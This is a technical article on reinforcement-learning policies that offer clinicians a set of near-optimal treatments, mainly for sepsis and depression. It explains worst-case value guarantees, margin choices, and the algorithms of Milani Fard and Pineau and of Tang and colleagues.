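# Reinforcement learning that offers clinicians a set of near-optimal treatments

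## Learned treatment policies and the case for offering more than one action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. Its algorithms search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that yields the largest total reward over time. The reward is a number that designers assign to outcomes they want or want to avoid. Medical researchers have applied the method to fluid dosing, mechanical ventilation, chemotherapy and insulin delivery. The learned policy usually maps a patient's current state to a single treatment. A set-valued policy maps the state to several treatments, and a clinician picks one of them.

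### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

Researchers in this field often study sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. According to Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, they do so because treatment is sequential, the outcomes are serious, and large collections of patient records exist. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics or antivirals. They also give intravenous fluids to maintain fluid balance, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, to maintain blood pressure (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023).

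After decades of research, it is still unclear how much fluid a given patient needs and when to start vasopressors, partly because the effects of a dose appear late. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that doctors often give fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, but that this can impair organ function and survival in the longer term. A rule that scored each dose by the next blood pressure reading could therefore encourage overtreatment.

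The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Time advances in steps, which last four hours in most sepsis work. At each step the patient is in a state *s*, a summary of vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. The clinician takes an action *a*, here a combination of a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose. The patient then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*, and the step yields a reward *r*. "Markov" means the model assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Unless the state includes trends, the model treats two patients with identical readings as the same, even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse.

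Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, learned set-valued policies for sepsis. The reward was +100 if the patient survived to discharge, −100 if the patient died in hospital, and 0 at every earlier step. The sum to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. They set γ to 0.99, so survival 18 steps (three days) away counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about 83, and a late death counts nearly as much as an early one.

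The Q-value, Q\*(s, a), is the expected total reward after action *a* in state *s*, provided that the best actions follow at every later step. The state value, V\*(s), is the highest Q-value available in that state. Each depends on the other:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V\*(s′)]  and  V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s, a),

where E stands for the average over the states s′ that may come next. An ordinary optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Rewards of ±100 make the numbers easy to read. Leaving the discount aside, a value of 62 corresponds to an 81 per cent chance of survival, since 0.81 × 100 − 0.19 × 100 = 62.

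Statisticians know the same problem as dynamic treatment regimes. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define such a regime as a sequence of decision rules, each of which takes the patient's whole recorded history as input rather than only the current state. They find the best regime by working backwards. They start with the treatment that has the best expected outcome at the last decision, then find the best treatment at each earlier decision, assuming the best treatment will be chosen at every later one.

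### Learning from records, and the AI Clinician

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, point out that learning by trial and error, as a game-playing program can, would expose hospital patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Researchers therefore rely on offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy is learned only from recorded decisions and outcomes. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 such healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Three had tested their models in a prospective trial with people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data.

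Records can support this kind of learning only under certain conditions. Wang and Tom require, among other things, that every admissible treatment had some chance of being used in patients with a given history, and that the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The second condition is especially hard to meet in intensive care because, as Zhao observes, the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that are only partly recorded.

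Later sepsis work is modelled on the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a Boston teaching hospital, and divided each patient's record into four-hour steps with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The researchers used 80 per cent of the admissions to count how often each action led from one state to another, and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then solved the resulting model for the policy with the highest expected return, using survival at 90 days as the basis of the reward. The policy recommends one action for each state.

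Other researchers copied the design closely. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis, 11 of which use four-hour steps. Tang and colleagues reused the data, the preprocessing and the number of states, but redefined the fluid doses in response to comments from a critical care physician.

Komorowski and colleagues claimed less for their system than some critics supposed. In their 2019 reply they called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and hoped the approach would reduce the huge variability of sepsis care to "a more rational set of choices". A policy that gives only one action per state narrows the choices much further than that.

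### From one action to a set

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2011, objected that ordinary policies are too prescriptive for medicine. Such policies leave little room for the doctor's input, they argued, and for that reason would struggle to win acceptance. They proposed a policy Π that maps each state *s* to a non-empty set Π(s) of the actions allowed there. The person may take any action in the set. Milani Fard and Pineau called this a non-deterministic policy. Tang and colleagues preferred "set-valued", because the mapping itself involves no chance: the same state always yields the same set. (A stochastic policy is something else again. It attaches a probability to each action and leaves the selection to a random draw.)

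In an example with invented numbers, a patient in a given state has five candidate treatments for the next four hours, and the highest Q-value among them is 62. The designers accept a margin ζ of 5 per cent, so the offered set includes every treatment with a Q-value of at least 0.95 × 62, or 58.9.

| Treatment for the next four hours | Q-value | Chance of survival | Offered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mL to 1 L of fluid, low-dose vasopressor | 62.0 | 81.0% | Yes |
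| Under 500 mL of fluid, medium-dose vasopressor | 61.0 | 80.5% | Yes |
| 1 to 2 L of fluid, no vasopressor | 59.5 | 79.8% | Yes |
| No fluid, high-dose vasopressor | 50.0 | 75.0% | No |
| No fluid, no vasopressor | 48.0 | 74.0% | No |

The clinician sees the first three treatments. In this state, a margin of 5 per cent amounts to 3.1 points of value, or about one and a half percentage points of survival. If clinicians always chose a treatment at the very edge of the margin, about 15 more patients in every thousand would die. Deciding whether that difference is negligible requires medical judgement.

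The cut-off in the example is also too simple. Q\* is the expected return if the best action is taken at every later step. A clinician who keeps taking the weaker option loses a little each time, and the total loss can exceed the margin. A set-valued policy has no single value, because it covers every ordinary policy that can be formed by picking one action from each set. With two options in each of 750 states, there are 2⁷⁵⁰ such policies, and patients' outcomes depend on who picks the actions and how.

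### Near-equal actions and thin evidence

Milani Fard and Pineau gave two reasons for offering a set of actions. First, even with perfect knowledge of how patients respond, the top few actions may differ by less than any doctor would care about, and the person who knows the patient can then choose among them. Second, any set of records covers a limited number of patients, so the data may not show which action is best.

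To identify nearly equal treatments, designers set a margin, as in the table, for how much expected benefit they are willing to give up. The algorithm keeps every action within that margin. If the value estimates are right, every action in the set is good, and choosing carelessly among them does little harm. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not necessarily shrink the set, because some treatments may work equally well.

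When evidence is thin, designers need a measure of confidence in each treatment's estimated value. Suppose the records behind the table contain hundreds of patients for most of the treatments but only a dozen who received high-dose vasopressor without fluid. The plausible range for that treatment might be 30 to 70. The range might be 61 to 63 for the low-dose treatment at the top of the table, 60 to 62 for the medium-dose one, and 59 to 60 for the 1 to 2 litres without vasopressor. A set of all the treatments that could still be the best would now include the high-dose vasopressor, because its true value may be as high as 70. It would exclude the 1 to 2 litres, which is almost certainly worse than the top treatment. The third option offered to the same patient, based on the same records, therefore depends on why the designers built the set.

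The two sets also differ in their risk to the patient. A clinician who picks blindly from the margin-based set gives up at most a little over one percentage point of survival at this decision. A clinician who picks blindly from the confidence-based set might choose the high-dose vasopressor, which would lower survival from 81 to 65 per cent if its true value is 30. A confidence-based set very probably contains the best action but can also contain poor ones, so it relies on the user to recognise the best choice, as Milani Fard and Pineau acknowledge. They worked out only the case of near-equal actions and left uncertainty to future research.

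In hospital data the two situations are hard to tell apart, because the values 62 and 61 are estimates, and two estimates can be close by chance while the true values are far apart. The estimates can also rest on few patients. Komorowski and colleagues report, as a point in the AI Clinician's favour, that in 513 of its 750 states more than 5 per cent of the patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, the recommendation rests on 5 per cent of the patients or fewer. Applying a margin to estimates this weak can produce a set of treatments that look nearly equal but are not, and a clinician who sees only a list of three treatments has no way to tell whether the evidence behind them is thin.

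### What the clinician can add

Survival is a popular reward because it is a clear goal and easy to measure. Tang and colleagues suspect that it also gives nearly equal values to many actions that another reward would distinguish. Several doses of a drug may keep patients alive equally often, while the largest causes severe side effects. Some patients would prefer the less invasive of two treatments if the odds of survival were similar. The reward also leaves out the cost of a treatment and the availability of equipment. A clinician or patient can weigh all of these factors when choosing from a set of treatments.

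Designers could instead try to write such considerations into the reward. But Zhao argues that the weights in a composite reward reflect judgements about severity, timing and trade-offs. If a slight change in the weights changes the learned policy, Zhao argues, this reveals a problem with the study's specification and doesn't establish which treatment is best. Offering a set of treatments lets clinicians make part of that judgement at the bedside, based on the patient's own preferences.

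Findings from examining the patient differ from preferences and costs because they bear on survival. The policy lacks this information about the patient's state, and changing the reward would not supply it. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGym*, a benchmark for treatment learning, that a shared policy assigns the same treatment to all patients with the same observed state, although they may respond to it differently. A doctor who hears fluid in a patient's lungs has good reason to pass over the 1 to 2 litres in the table, because its Q-value describes the average patient in that state rather than this one. For the same reason, the right treatment may lie outside the offered set altogether. The doctor can still give that treatment if the set is advisory, but not if it is enforced, meaning that the doctor can select only from the set.

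The first safety question about any such system is whether every option it offers is safe. The answer depends on the margin, the quality of the estimates, and what the reward included. Zhao warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, since optimisation can override them when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

It also matters whether clinicians choose well. They may accept, modify, delay or ignore advice, so the treatment a patient receives depends on both the clinician and the system. The evidence so far gives no reason to assume that clinicians will choose well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with 228 critical care physicians. The quality of decisions was about the same when physicians saw a list of options to consider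 as when they received no advice.

Someone has to answer for the result of a treatment. If a patient dies after a doctor chooses the third of three listed treatments, the doctor made the final choice, but the developers set the reward and the margin that put that treatment on the list, and the hospital chose to install the system.

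## Keeping every offered choice close to the best outcome

A set of treatments is safe to offer only if no choice from it does much harm. This has to hold over the patient's whole course of treatment, because clinicians will choose from such sets every few hours and small losses add up. Milani Fard and Pineau expressed this requirement as a worst-case calculation, which Tang and colleagues later built on in their sepsis work.

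### The worst-case value

Take a set-valued policy Π. Its worst-case value in a state is the expected total reward if the person picks the worst offered action there, and again in every later state:

V(s) = min Q(s, a) over all actions a in Π(s)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V and Q without a star are worst-case values. The equations have the same form as those for V\* and Q\*, except that a minimum over the offered actions replaces the maximum over all actions. The policy respects a margin ζ if

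V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V\*(s) in every state s.

The requirement applies in every state, which protects patients in rare conditions. If it applied only to the average patient on admission, a policy could meet it while offering treatments with outcomes far worse than the best available in a state that one patient in a thousand reaches.

To compute V, Milani Fard and Pineau remove all actions outside the offered sets, reverse the sign of every reward, and solve for the best policy in the usual way. The best policy for the reversed rewards is the worst one for the real rewards.

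The guarantee has to hold for any choice among the offered treatments because the designers cannot predict what doctors will choose. A patient may also see several doctors who prefer different options. Taking the worst offered action in every state gives the minimum expected reward, so a guarantee based on that minimum holds however the doctors switch between options. This is pessimistic, since no doctor tries to choose the worst treatment, but it requires no assumptions about how doctors choose.

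The worst-case guarantee assumes that clinicians use no relevant information beyond the recorded state. Suppose two treatments each save 80 per cent of the patients in some state. Half of those patients have a 95 per cent chance of survival with treatment A and 65 per cent with treatment B, and the other half have the reverse. The recorded state doesn't distinguish the two groups, so the worst-case value corresponds to 80 per cent survival. A clinician who reads the bedside signs correctly will save 95 per cent of these patients, but one who consistently misreads them will save 65 per cent. The guarantee therefore covers choices made at random or from the recorded state, but not choices that depend on information the model lacks, which are the choices that offering a set is meant to allow.

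### Why a list of individually good actions fails

The earlier table of sepsis treatments used the simplest rule for building a set:

Π(s) = all actions a with Q\*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V\*(s).

This rule takes perfect later choices for granted.

Suppose a patient faces three decisions. At each, the best treatment carries no risk of death and the second-best adds a 5 per cent risk. Survival scores 1, death scores 0, and there is no discounting, so V\* is 1 throughout. The second-best treatment has a Q\*-value of 0.95 at every decision, because Q\* assumes that the best treatment will follow at any later decisions. With a 5 per cent margin the cut-off is also 0.95, so the second-best treatment is on the list each time. If the clinician always chooses it, the patient's chance of survival falls to 0.95³, or 0.857, a risk of more than 14 per cent when the designers intended 5. Over the 18 decisions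 of a three-day stay, the same list would allow survival to fall to 0.95¹⁸, about 40 per cent.

To keep the promise in the three-decision case, the designers can offer the second-best treatment at only one of the three decisions. To offer an alternative at all three, they must limit the added risk of each alternative to at most about 1.7 per cent. Because all the decisions in a stay share the same margin, the limit drops to about 0.3 per cent each for 18 decisions.

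Tang and colleagues saw the same failure on FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which a character must cross a grid without falling into the water. For margins below 4 per cent, the list based on Q\* violated the margin while offering only slightly more actions than their near-greedy rule, which judges each action by the worst-case value of what follows. At larger margins, the worst-case value of the list fell below 10 per cent of the optimum.

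An earlier conference paper by Milani Fard and Pineau, *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, gives an example of how offering an option in one state can rule out offering one in another. An agent passes through three states in a row. In each of the first two it can take an action worth 0 or one worth −3, and in the third an action worth 100 or one worth 99. The best total is 100 and the margin is 5 per cent, so the worst case must not fall below 95. Any one of the weaker actions is acceptable alone, as the totals are 97, 97 and 99, but offering all three allows a total of 93. The designers can offer the weaker action in the first and third states, or in the second and third, with a worst case of 96 either way. Neither arrangement has room for another option, so a person or a rule has to decide whether the first or the second state gets the extra choice.

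The assumption of perfect later choices also appears in a blood-pressure study. In *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Marrero, Lavieri and colleagues (2021) simulated each treatment many times and kept those that did not differ from the best by a statistically significant amount. They used the method to find treatment options for 16.72 million American adults. The basic version assumes that later treatments are optimal, though Marrero and colleagues point out that changing a single line of the algorithm allows later choices to come from the offered sets instead. Even with that change, the method would not give a margin in Milani Fard and Pineau's sense, because significance depends on the number of simulation runs as well as the size of the difference. A noisy comparison can therefore let in a considerably worse treatment.

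### What a fixed loss per step can cost

Designers can also state the margin as an absolute amount. They offer every action whose Q\*-value is within ε of the best, for instance within 1 point on a scale that runs to 100. Tang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The proof adds up the possible losses at each step of treatment. At the current step, the worst offered action loses at most ε compared with the best. The next step adds a loss of at most γε, the one after that at most γ²ε, and so on, so the total is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, as in the sepsis work, the multiplier is 100, so a loss of 1 point per step, which looks negligible on any single list, could add up to 100 points.

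That figure applies to a process that never ends. If a stay has at most 18 decisions, the sum stops after 18 terms and the multiplier is about 16.5. In the three-decision example, which has no discounting, the multiplier is 3 and the limit on the loss is 15 percentage points, close to the actual loss of 14.3.

Under this formula, designers would have to set ε at 0.05 points to keep the total loss within 5 points when γ is 0.99. If survival scores +100 and death −100, 0.05 points equals a difference of 0.025 percentage points in the chance of survival. Designers could not detect so small a difference between two treatments in any hospital database, and few treatments would qualify. On FrozenLake, Tang and colleagues found that the additive rule offered fewer actions than their relative rule at margins up to 4 per cent, and left part of the permitted loss unused.

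### Finding the largest permissible sets

Many set-valued policies stay within a given margin of the best outcome, including the ordinary policy that offers only the best action. Milani Fard and Pineau looked for the policy within the margin that offers the most options in total, so that doctors would be more likely to accept it.

Their exact method is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are ordinary numbers and others must be whole numbers. For each state and action, an unknown x(s, a) equals 1 if the policy offers the action and 0 if it does not. For each state there is also a worst-case value V(s). The program maximises

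Σ μ(s) · V(s) + (Vmax − Vmin) · Σ x(s, a),

where μ(s) is the share of patients who start in state s, and Vmax and Vmin are upper and lower limits on the total reward. The solution has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V\*(s) in every state.
- Every state has at least one offered action.
- V(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] + Vmax · (1 − x(s, a)) for every state and action.

The last condition prevents V(s) from exceeding the value of the worst offered action. When x(s, a) is 1, action a is offered, the final term is zero, and V(s) cannot exceed that action's value. When x(s, a) is 0, the final term adds Vmax, which makes the condition too loose to have any effect.

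The factor Vmax − Vmin in the objective is large enough for one more option to outweigh any fall in value that it causes. The program therefore includes as many options as the margin allows, and uses patients' expected outcomes only to choose between policies with the same number of options. With a 5 per cent margin, it will accept any loss up to 5 per cent if that allows more options, so designers can't count on the loss staying well below the limit.

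A count of options is also a crude measure of choice. Two adjacent doses of the same drug count as much as two different treatments, and a list of nine options and a list of one together count the same as two lists of five. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest adding up the logarithms of the list lengths instead, which favours the two lists of five, but they kept the plain count because it was easier to optimise. Engineers who design robot controllers have a more flexible measure. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) penalise the removal of each action, with higher penalties for actions that the user would miss more. They can also weight each penalty by how likely the system is to reach the state where the action is removed. A hospital could use such penalties to favour keeping a drug-free option over a sixth dose level.

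The mixed-integer program is slow to solve because, in the worst case, a general-purpose solver has to consider every combination of offered and withheld actions. The number of combinations doubles with each additional state-action pair, and the sepsis model, with 750 states and 25 actions, has up to 18,750 pairs. Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that no fundamentally faster method exists, but they could not prove it. Dräger and colleagues proved that a closely related problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Each offered action uses up part of the allowed loss, much as each item uses up part of the bag's capacity. The proof does not settle Milani Fard and Pineau's question,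 because Dräger and colleagues weight the actions and impose the guarantee only in the starting state.

Milani Fard and Pineau's second method is a search. It begins with what they call the conservative policy, which offers an action only if

r(s, a) + γ · (1 − ζ) · E[V\*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ζ) · V\*(s).

This test assumes that later choices will use up the entire margin, so any treatment that passes is safe. But the test can be very strict. When the only reward is for survival at the end, r is 0 at every earlier step and the factor 1 − ζ cancels out. The test then reduces to Q\*(s, a) ≥ V\*(s), so only treatments that tie for best can pass before the final decision.

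From this starting point, the search adds one option at a time and recomputes the worst-case value after each addition. Adding an option can never raise that value, so once a policy violates the margin, every larger policy that contains it does too, and the search can skip them all. The running time still grows exponentially, but with the number of options that can be added to the conservative policy without violating the margin, rather than with the size of the whole problem.

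The search can be shortened for treatment plans in which a patient can never return to an earlier state, because adding an option at one stage then changes the worst-case values of earlier stages only. In each state, the search needs to try only the best action not yet on the list, and Milani Fard and Pineau prove that it misses no permissible policies. If patients can return to a state, as in the sepsis model, adding an option may change the ranking of the others, and the shortened search may miss some permissible policies.

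On small random problems, the search became faster than the mixed-integer program as the number of states and actions grew. The search slowed down as the margin widened, while the program's running time stayed about the same. Milani Fard and Pineau said the search was practical for up to a few hundred state-action pairs.

### The depression example

Their medical test used data from a clinical trial in which more than 4,000 people with depression went through up to four steps of treatment. A patient's state consisted of the current step and a symptom severity score, which they divided into four bands. With 19 treatments, this made 304 state-action pairs, too many for the mixed-integer program. The reward was 1 if the patient reached remission at any step and 0 otherwise. They estimated the chances of remission, and of moving between bands, from the frequencies in the trial.

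The table shows which treatments the search offered at the second step as the margin widened. Each column lists only the treatments that are not in the columns to its left.

| Symptom score | Best treatment (ζ = 0) | Added at ζ = 1% | Added at ζ = 1.5% | Added at ζ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to under 9 | Cognitive therapy | None | Sertraline | Bupropion; citalopram with buspirone |
| 9 to under 12 | Citalopram with bupropion | None | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | None |
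| 12 to under 16 | Venlafaxine | None | Citalopram with buspirone | Cognitive therapy |
| 16 to 27 | Cognitive therapy | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | None | None |
| Running time | 1.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 118.7 seconds |

Across the four bands, the number of options rises from 4 to 11 as the margin increases from 0 to 2 per cent. Some of the alternatives differ in ways that patients care about. In the mildest band, for example, a margin of 1.5 per cent lets a patient choose between talking therapy and a drug.

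The margins are much finer than the data can support. The 2 per cent margin is relative to the chance of remission, so if that chance is 50 per cent, the permitted loss is one percentage point. A remission rate of 30 per cent measured in 100 patients has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Many of the treatments had to be compared within one severity band at one step, where even a trial of 4,000 people leaves few patients to compare. Cognitive therapy comes out best in the mildest and most severe bands but not in the two between them, a pattern that may be real but could easily be chance. The guarantee applies to a model fitted to the observed remission rates. If those rates are off by several points, a worst case within 2 per cent of the model's optimum may be much further from the true optimum.

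Milani Fard and Pineau tested sensitivity to error in the conference paper, but only on random problems. They added random noise to the rewards and counted how many options entered or left the sets at a 2 per cent margin. The sets changed "somewhat, but not drastically", even when the noise was about as large as the rewards. They did not measure whether the worst-case value stayed within the margin under the true rewards, and it can fall outside the margin even when the sets are stable.

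They left open how to choose the margin in advance. They suggest that a doctor might use the full table as a guideline, reading from the narrow columns when relying on the system and from the wide ones when relying more on his or her own assessment. If each wider column contains the narrower ones, as it does here, a doctor who moves between columns never does worse than the widest one allows. But the largest policy for a 2 per cent margin need not contain the largest policy for 1 per cent, because adding options in one state can rule out options in another. If the columns do not nest, a doctor who combines them may do worse than even the widest column allows. The approach was tested only by players of a web-navigation game, not by clinicians.

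### What 5 per cent means

The loss of survival that a relative margin permits depends on how the designers score survival and death. Suppose ζ is 5 per cent and there is again no discounting. If survival scores 1 and death 0, the value of a state is the chance of survival, p, and the permitted loss is 0.05 × p. If survival scores +100 and death −100, the value is 200p − 100, and the permitted loss, converted back into a chance of survival, is 0.05 × (p − 0.5).

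| Best achievable survival | Permitted loss, scores 0 and 1 | Permitted loss, scores −100 and +100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 percentage points | 2.25 percentage points |
| 81% | 4.05 percentage points | 1.55 percentage points |
| 55% | 2.75 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points |
| 40% | 2.00 percentage points | Rule breaks down |

In the last row, the best treatment has a value of −20 on the second scale. Ninety-five per cent of −20 is −19, which is higher than −20, so even the best treatment fails the test and the offered set is empty. If the best treatment gives exactly 50 per cent survival, its value is 0, and only treatments that tie with it pass.

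The choice of scale does not matter for a policy that names one action, because both scales rank the treatments identically. With a relative margin, however, the scale determines whether a patient's 55 per cent chance of survival may fall by 2.75 percentage points or by 0.25. An absolute margin avoids this problem because designers can convert ε from one scale to the other by multiplying it by a constant.

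Tang and colleagues state that their definition requires V\* to be zero or more in every state. With their sepsis rewards of ±100, V\* is negative for patients who are more likely to die than survive. In those states the learning algorithm falls back on the ordinary update, which assumes that the best action follows. They also found that the sets were larger on average in healthier states, and suggested that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. That may be true, but the reward scale alone would also tend to produce larger sets in those states, because the permitted loss is nine times as large at 95 per cent survival as at 55.

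They preferred a relative margin because they were concerned about the sickest patients. They argue that a fixed loss that is acceptable in a healthy state could be devastating in a sick one. A loss of 5 percentage points lowers one patient's chance of survival from 95 to 90 per cent, but it halves the chance of another who started at 10. The argument has force, but it measures harm against the chance of survival. Measured against the chance of death, a relative margin allows the largest proportional increase among the healthiest patients. On the 0-to-1 scale, a 5 per cent margin lets deaths among the healthiest patients in the table rise from 5 in a hundred to 9.75, nearly double. If designers instead allowed deaths to rise by 5 per cent of their present number, the permitted loss would be 0.25 points at 95 per cent survival and 2.25 points at 55. The designers have to decide which patients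 should bear the added risk of wider choice, because percentages cannot settle that, and they should state the result in extra deaths per hundred patients for each level of illness.

### Borrowing from non-inferiority trials

Clinical researchers face a similar decision when they test a treatment that is cheaper or gentler than the established one but may be slightly less effective. In a non-inferiority trial, they ask whether the new treatment is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They express that margin in terms of the medical outcome, such as a difference in 30-day mortality, and must justify it.

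The margin is justified partly by what patients gain in return, such as fewer side effects or a shorter stay. Justifying an offered set would mean naming the benefits that a choice makes possible in a particular state. A margin that lets a patient avoid an invasive treatment is easier to defend than one that adds another dose of the same drug to the options, and there is no obvious reason for ζ to be the same in both cases.

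The established treatment's benefit limits how large the margin can be. If a drug saves 3 more patients in a hundred than a placebo does, a margin of 4 would let a useless treatment pass. For a learned policy, the natural comparison is the care patients already receive. Suppose present care achieves 80 per cent survival and the best learned policy would achieve 83. A 5 per cent margin on the 0-to-1 scale permits a loss of 4.15 points, so the worst case is 78.85 per cent. The offered sets could satisfy their guarantee and still leave patients worse off than under present care. A margin below 3 points would rule this out if both survival estimates are right.

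Trial statisticians also know a version of the three-decision problem, which they call biocreep. If each new treatment only has to be almost as good as the last, and then becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a treatment that is no better than a placebo. Comparing every new treatment with the original standard helps to prevent this. Similarly, the worst-case requirement compares the entire course of treatment with V\* rather than each step with the one before.

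A trial is stricter about uncertainty, because the new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. A small trial with a promising average will therefore usually fail. Milani Fard and Pineau's requirement compares two single numbers, V and V\*, calculated from the same fitted model. A set with an estimated worst-case loss of 4.9 per cent therefore passes a 5 per cent margin even if the data are equally consistent with a loss of 15 per cent.

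## Learning the sets from recorded treatment

Both of Milani Fard and Pineau's methods start from a known model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and treatment. Neither method can handle a problem as large as the sepsis model. Tang and colleagues designed an algorithm for problems of this size. It learns worst-case values directly from observed steps of treatment, without estimating the probability of each next state.

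Tang and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning fails when each possible set of treatments is treated as one action, even if a computer could handle the number of actions. With 25 treatments, each state would have 2²⁵ − 1 actions, or about 33.6 million. The method fails because the worst member of a set never has a higher value than the best member offered alone, so an algorithm that maximises worst-case value can always do at least as well with a single treatment. Larger sets appear only if a separate rule admits more than the best treatment.

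### One update at a time

The algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that starts with a guess for every Q-value and corrects it after each observed step. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Estimate V\* with a separate run of ordinary Q-learning, and set every worst-case estimate Q(s, a) to zero.
2. Take one observed step: a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
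3. Form a candidate set for the next state from all actions a′ with Q(s′, a′) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V\*(s′).
4. If the candidate set contains any actions, find the lowest Q(s′, a′) among them and update the estimate for the step just taken: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]. The step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves.
5. If the candidate set is empty, make the same update with the highest Q(s′, a′) among all actions. This is the ordinary, "greedy" update.

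Steps 2 to 5 repeat many times. The final policy offers every action that passes the test in step 3.

Suppose a patient moves to a state where V\* is 62. With a 5 per cent margin, the cut-off is 58.9. The current estimates for five treatments there are 61, 60, 59, 50 and 48, so the first three form the candidate set. The update uses the lowest of these, 59. If there is no immediate reward and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 59, or about 58.4. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 60 for the treatment just given would fall to 59.84. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest estimate, 61, so the target would be about 60.4 and the estimate of 60 would rise slightly.

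The fallback in step 5 matters most at the beginning, when every estimate is zero. In states where V\* is positive, no treatment passes the test at first, so the algorithm behaves like ordinary Q-learning. As the estimates rise towards V\*, treatments begin to pass, and the minimum in step 4 then lowers the estimates towards what the worst permitted choices would yield.

V\* is itself an estimate, so an error in it shifts the cut-off. If the first run overestimates V\*, the sets exclude good treatments, and if it underestimates V\*, they include treatments that lose more value than the designers intended.

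In a simulator, the algorithm chooses its own actions, some at random, and observes the results. For the sepsis work, Tang and colleagues drew patients at random from the training records and replayed what had happened to them. The update works the same way on replayed steps, but it can correct the estimates only for treatments that doctors gave.

### How two rules share out the margin

The test in step 3 comes from what Tang and colleagues call the near-greedy rule, which offers an action if

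r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] ≥ (1 − ζ) · V\*(s).

Here V(s′) is the worst-case value of the sets the policy offers later. The conservative rule, which Milani Fard and Pineau used as the starting point for their search, replaces V(s′) with (1 − ζ) · V\*(s′). It assumes that later choices will use up the entire margin, even if they cannot.

A little algebra shows how strict that assumption is. Since γ · E[V\*(s′)] equals Q\*(s, a) − r(s, a), the conservative rule becomes

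V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ ζ / (1 − ζ) · r(s, a).

The left side is the loss from taking this action once and the best actions afterwards. An action passes only if this loss is no more than a set fraction of its immediate reward, about 5.3 per cent when ζ is 5 per cent. An action with no immediate reward therefore passes only if it ties with the best, however wide the margin. When designers reward only survival at the end, this applies to every decision before the last. If the immediate reward is negative, even the best action fails.

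In the three-decision example, the second-best treatment adds a 5 per cent risk of death at each decision, and the margin is also 5 per cent. The near-greedy rule is easiest to apply backwards, starting from the third decision. There, the riskier treatment has a value of 0.95, which just meets the cut-off, so it is included and the worst-case value becomes 0.95. At the second decision, the best treatment is worth 1 × 0.95 and passes, but the riskier one is worth 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, and fails because the later choice has already used up the margin. The riskier treatment fails at the first decision for the same reason.

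The conservative rule gives the same sets in this case. The two rules differ once the alternatives carry less risk:

| Risk added by the second-best treatment | Near-greedy rule offers it at | Worst-case survival | Conservative rule offers it at | Worst-case survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Third decision | 95.0% | Third decision | 95.0% |
| 2% | Second and third | 96.0% | Third decision | 98.0% |
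| 1.6% | All three | 95.3% | Third decision | 98.4% |

The near-greedy rule works from the values of the sets actually offered, so earlier decisions can use any allowed loss left over from later ones, but the later decisions always have first use of it. In the 5 per cent case, the designers could offer the riskier treatment at any one of the three decisions, and the rule offers it at the last. The rule doesn't take into account that a choice on the first day may matter more to the patient.

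The near-greedy rule can also use the margin badly. Suppose the last decision has an alternative that loses 4 points out of 100, and two earlier decisions each have one that loses 2. With a margin of 5 points, the rule offers the 4-point alternative, which leaves too little of the margin for the other two. The mixed-integer program would offer the two 2-point alternatives instead.

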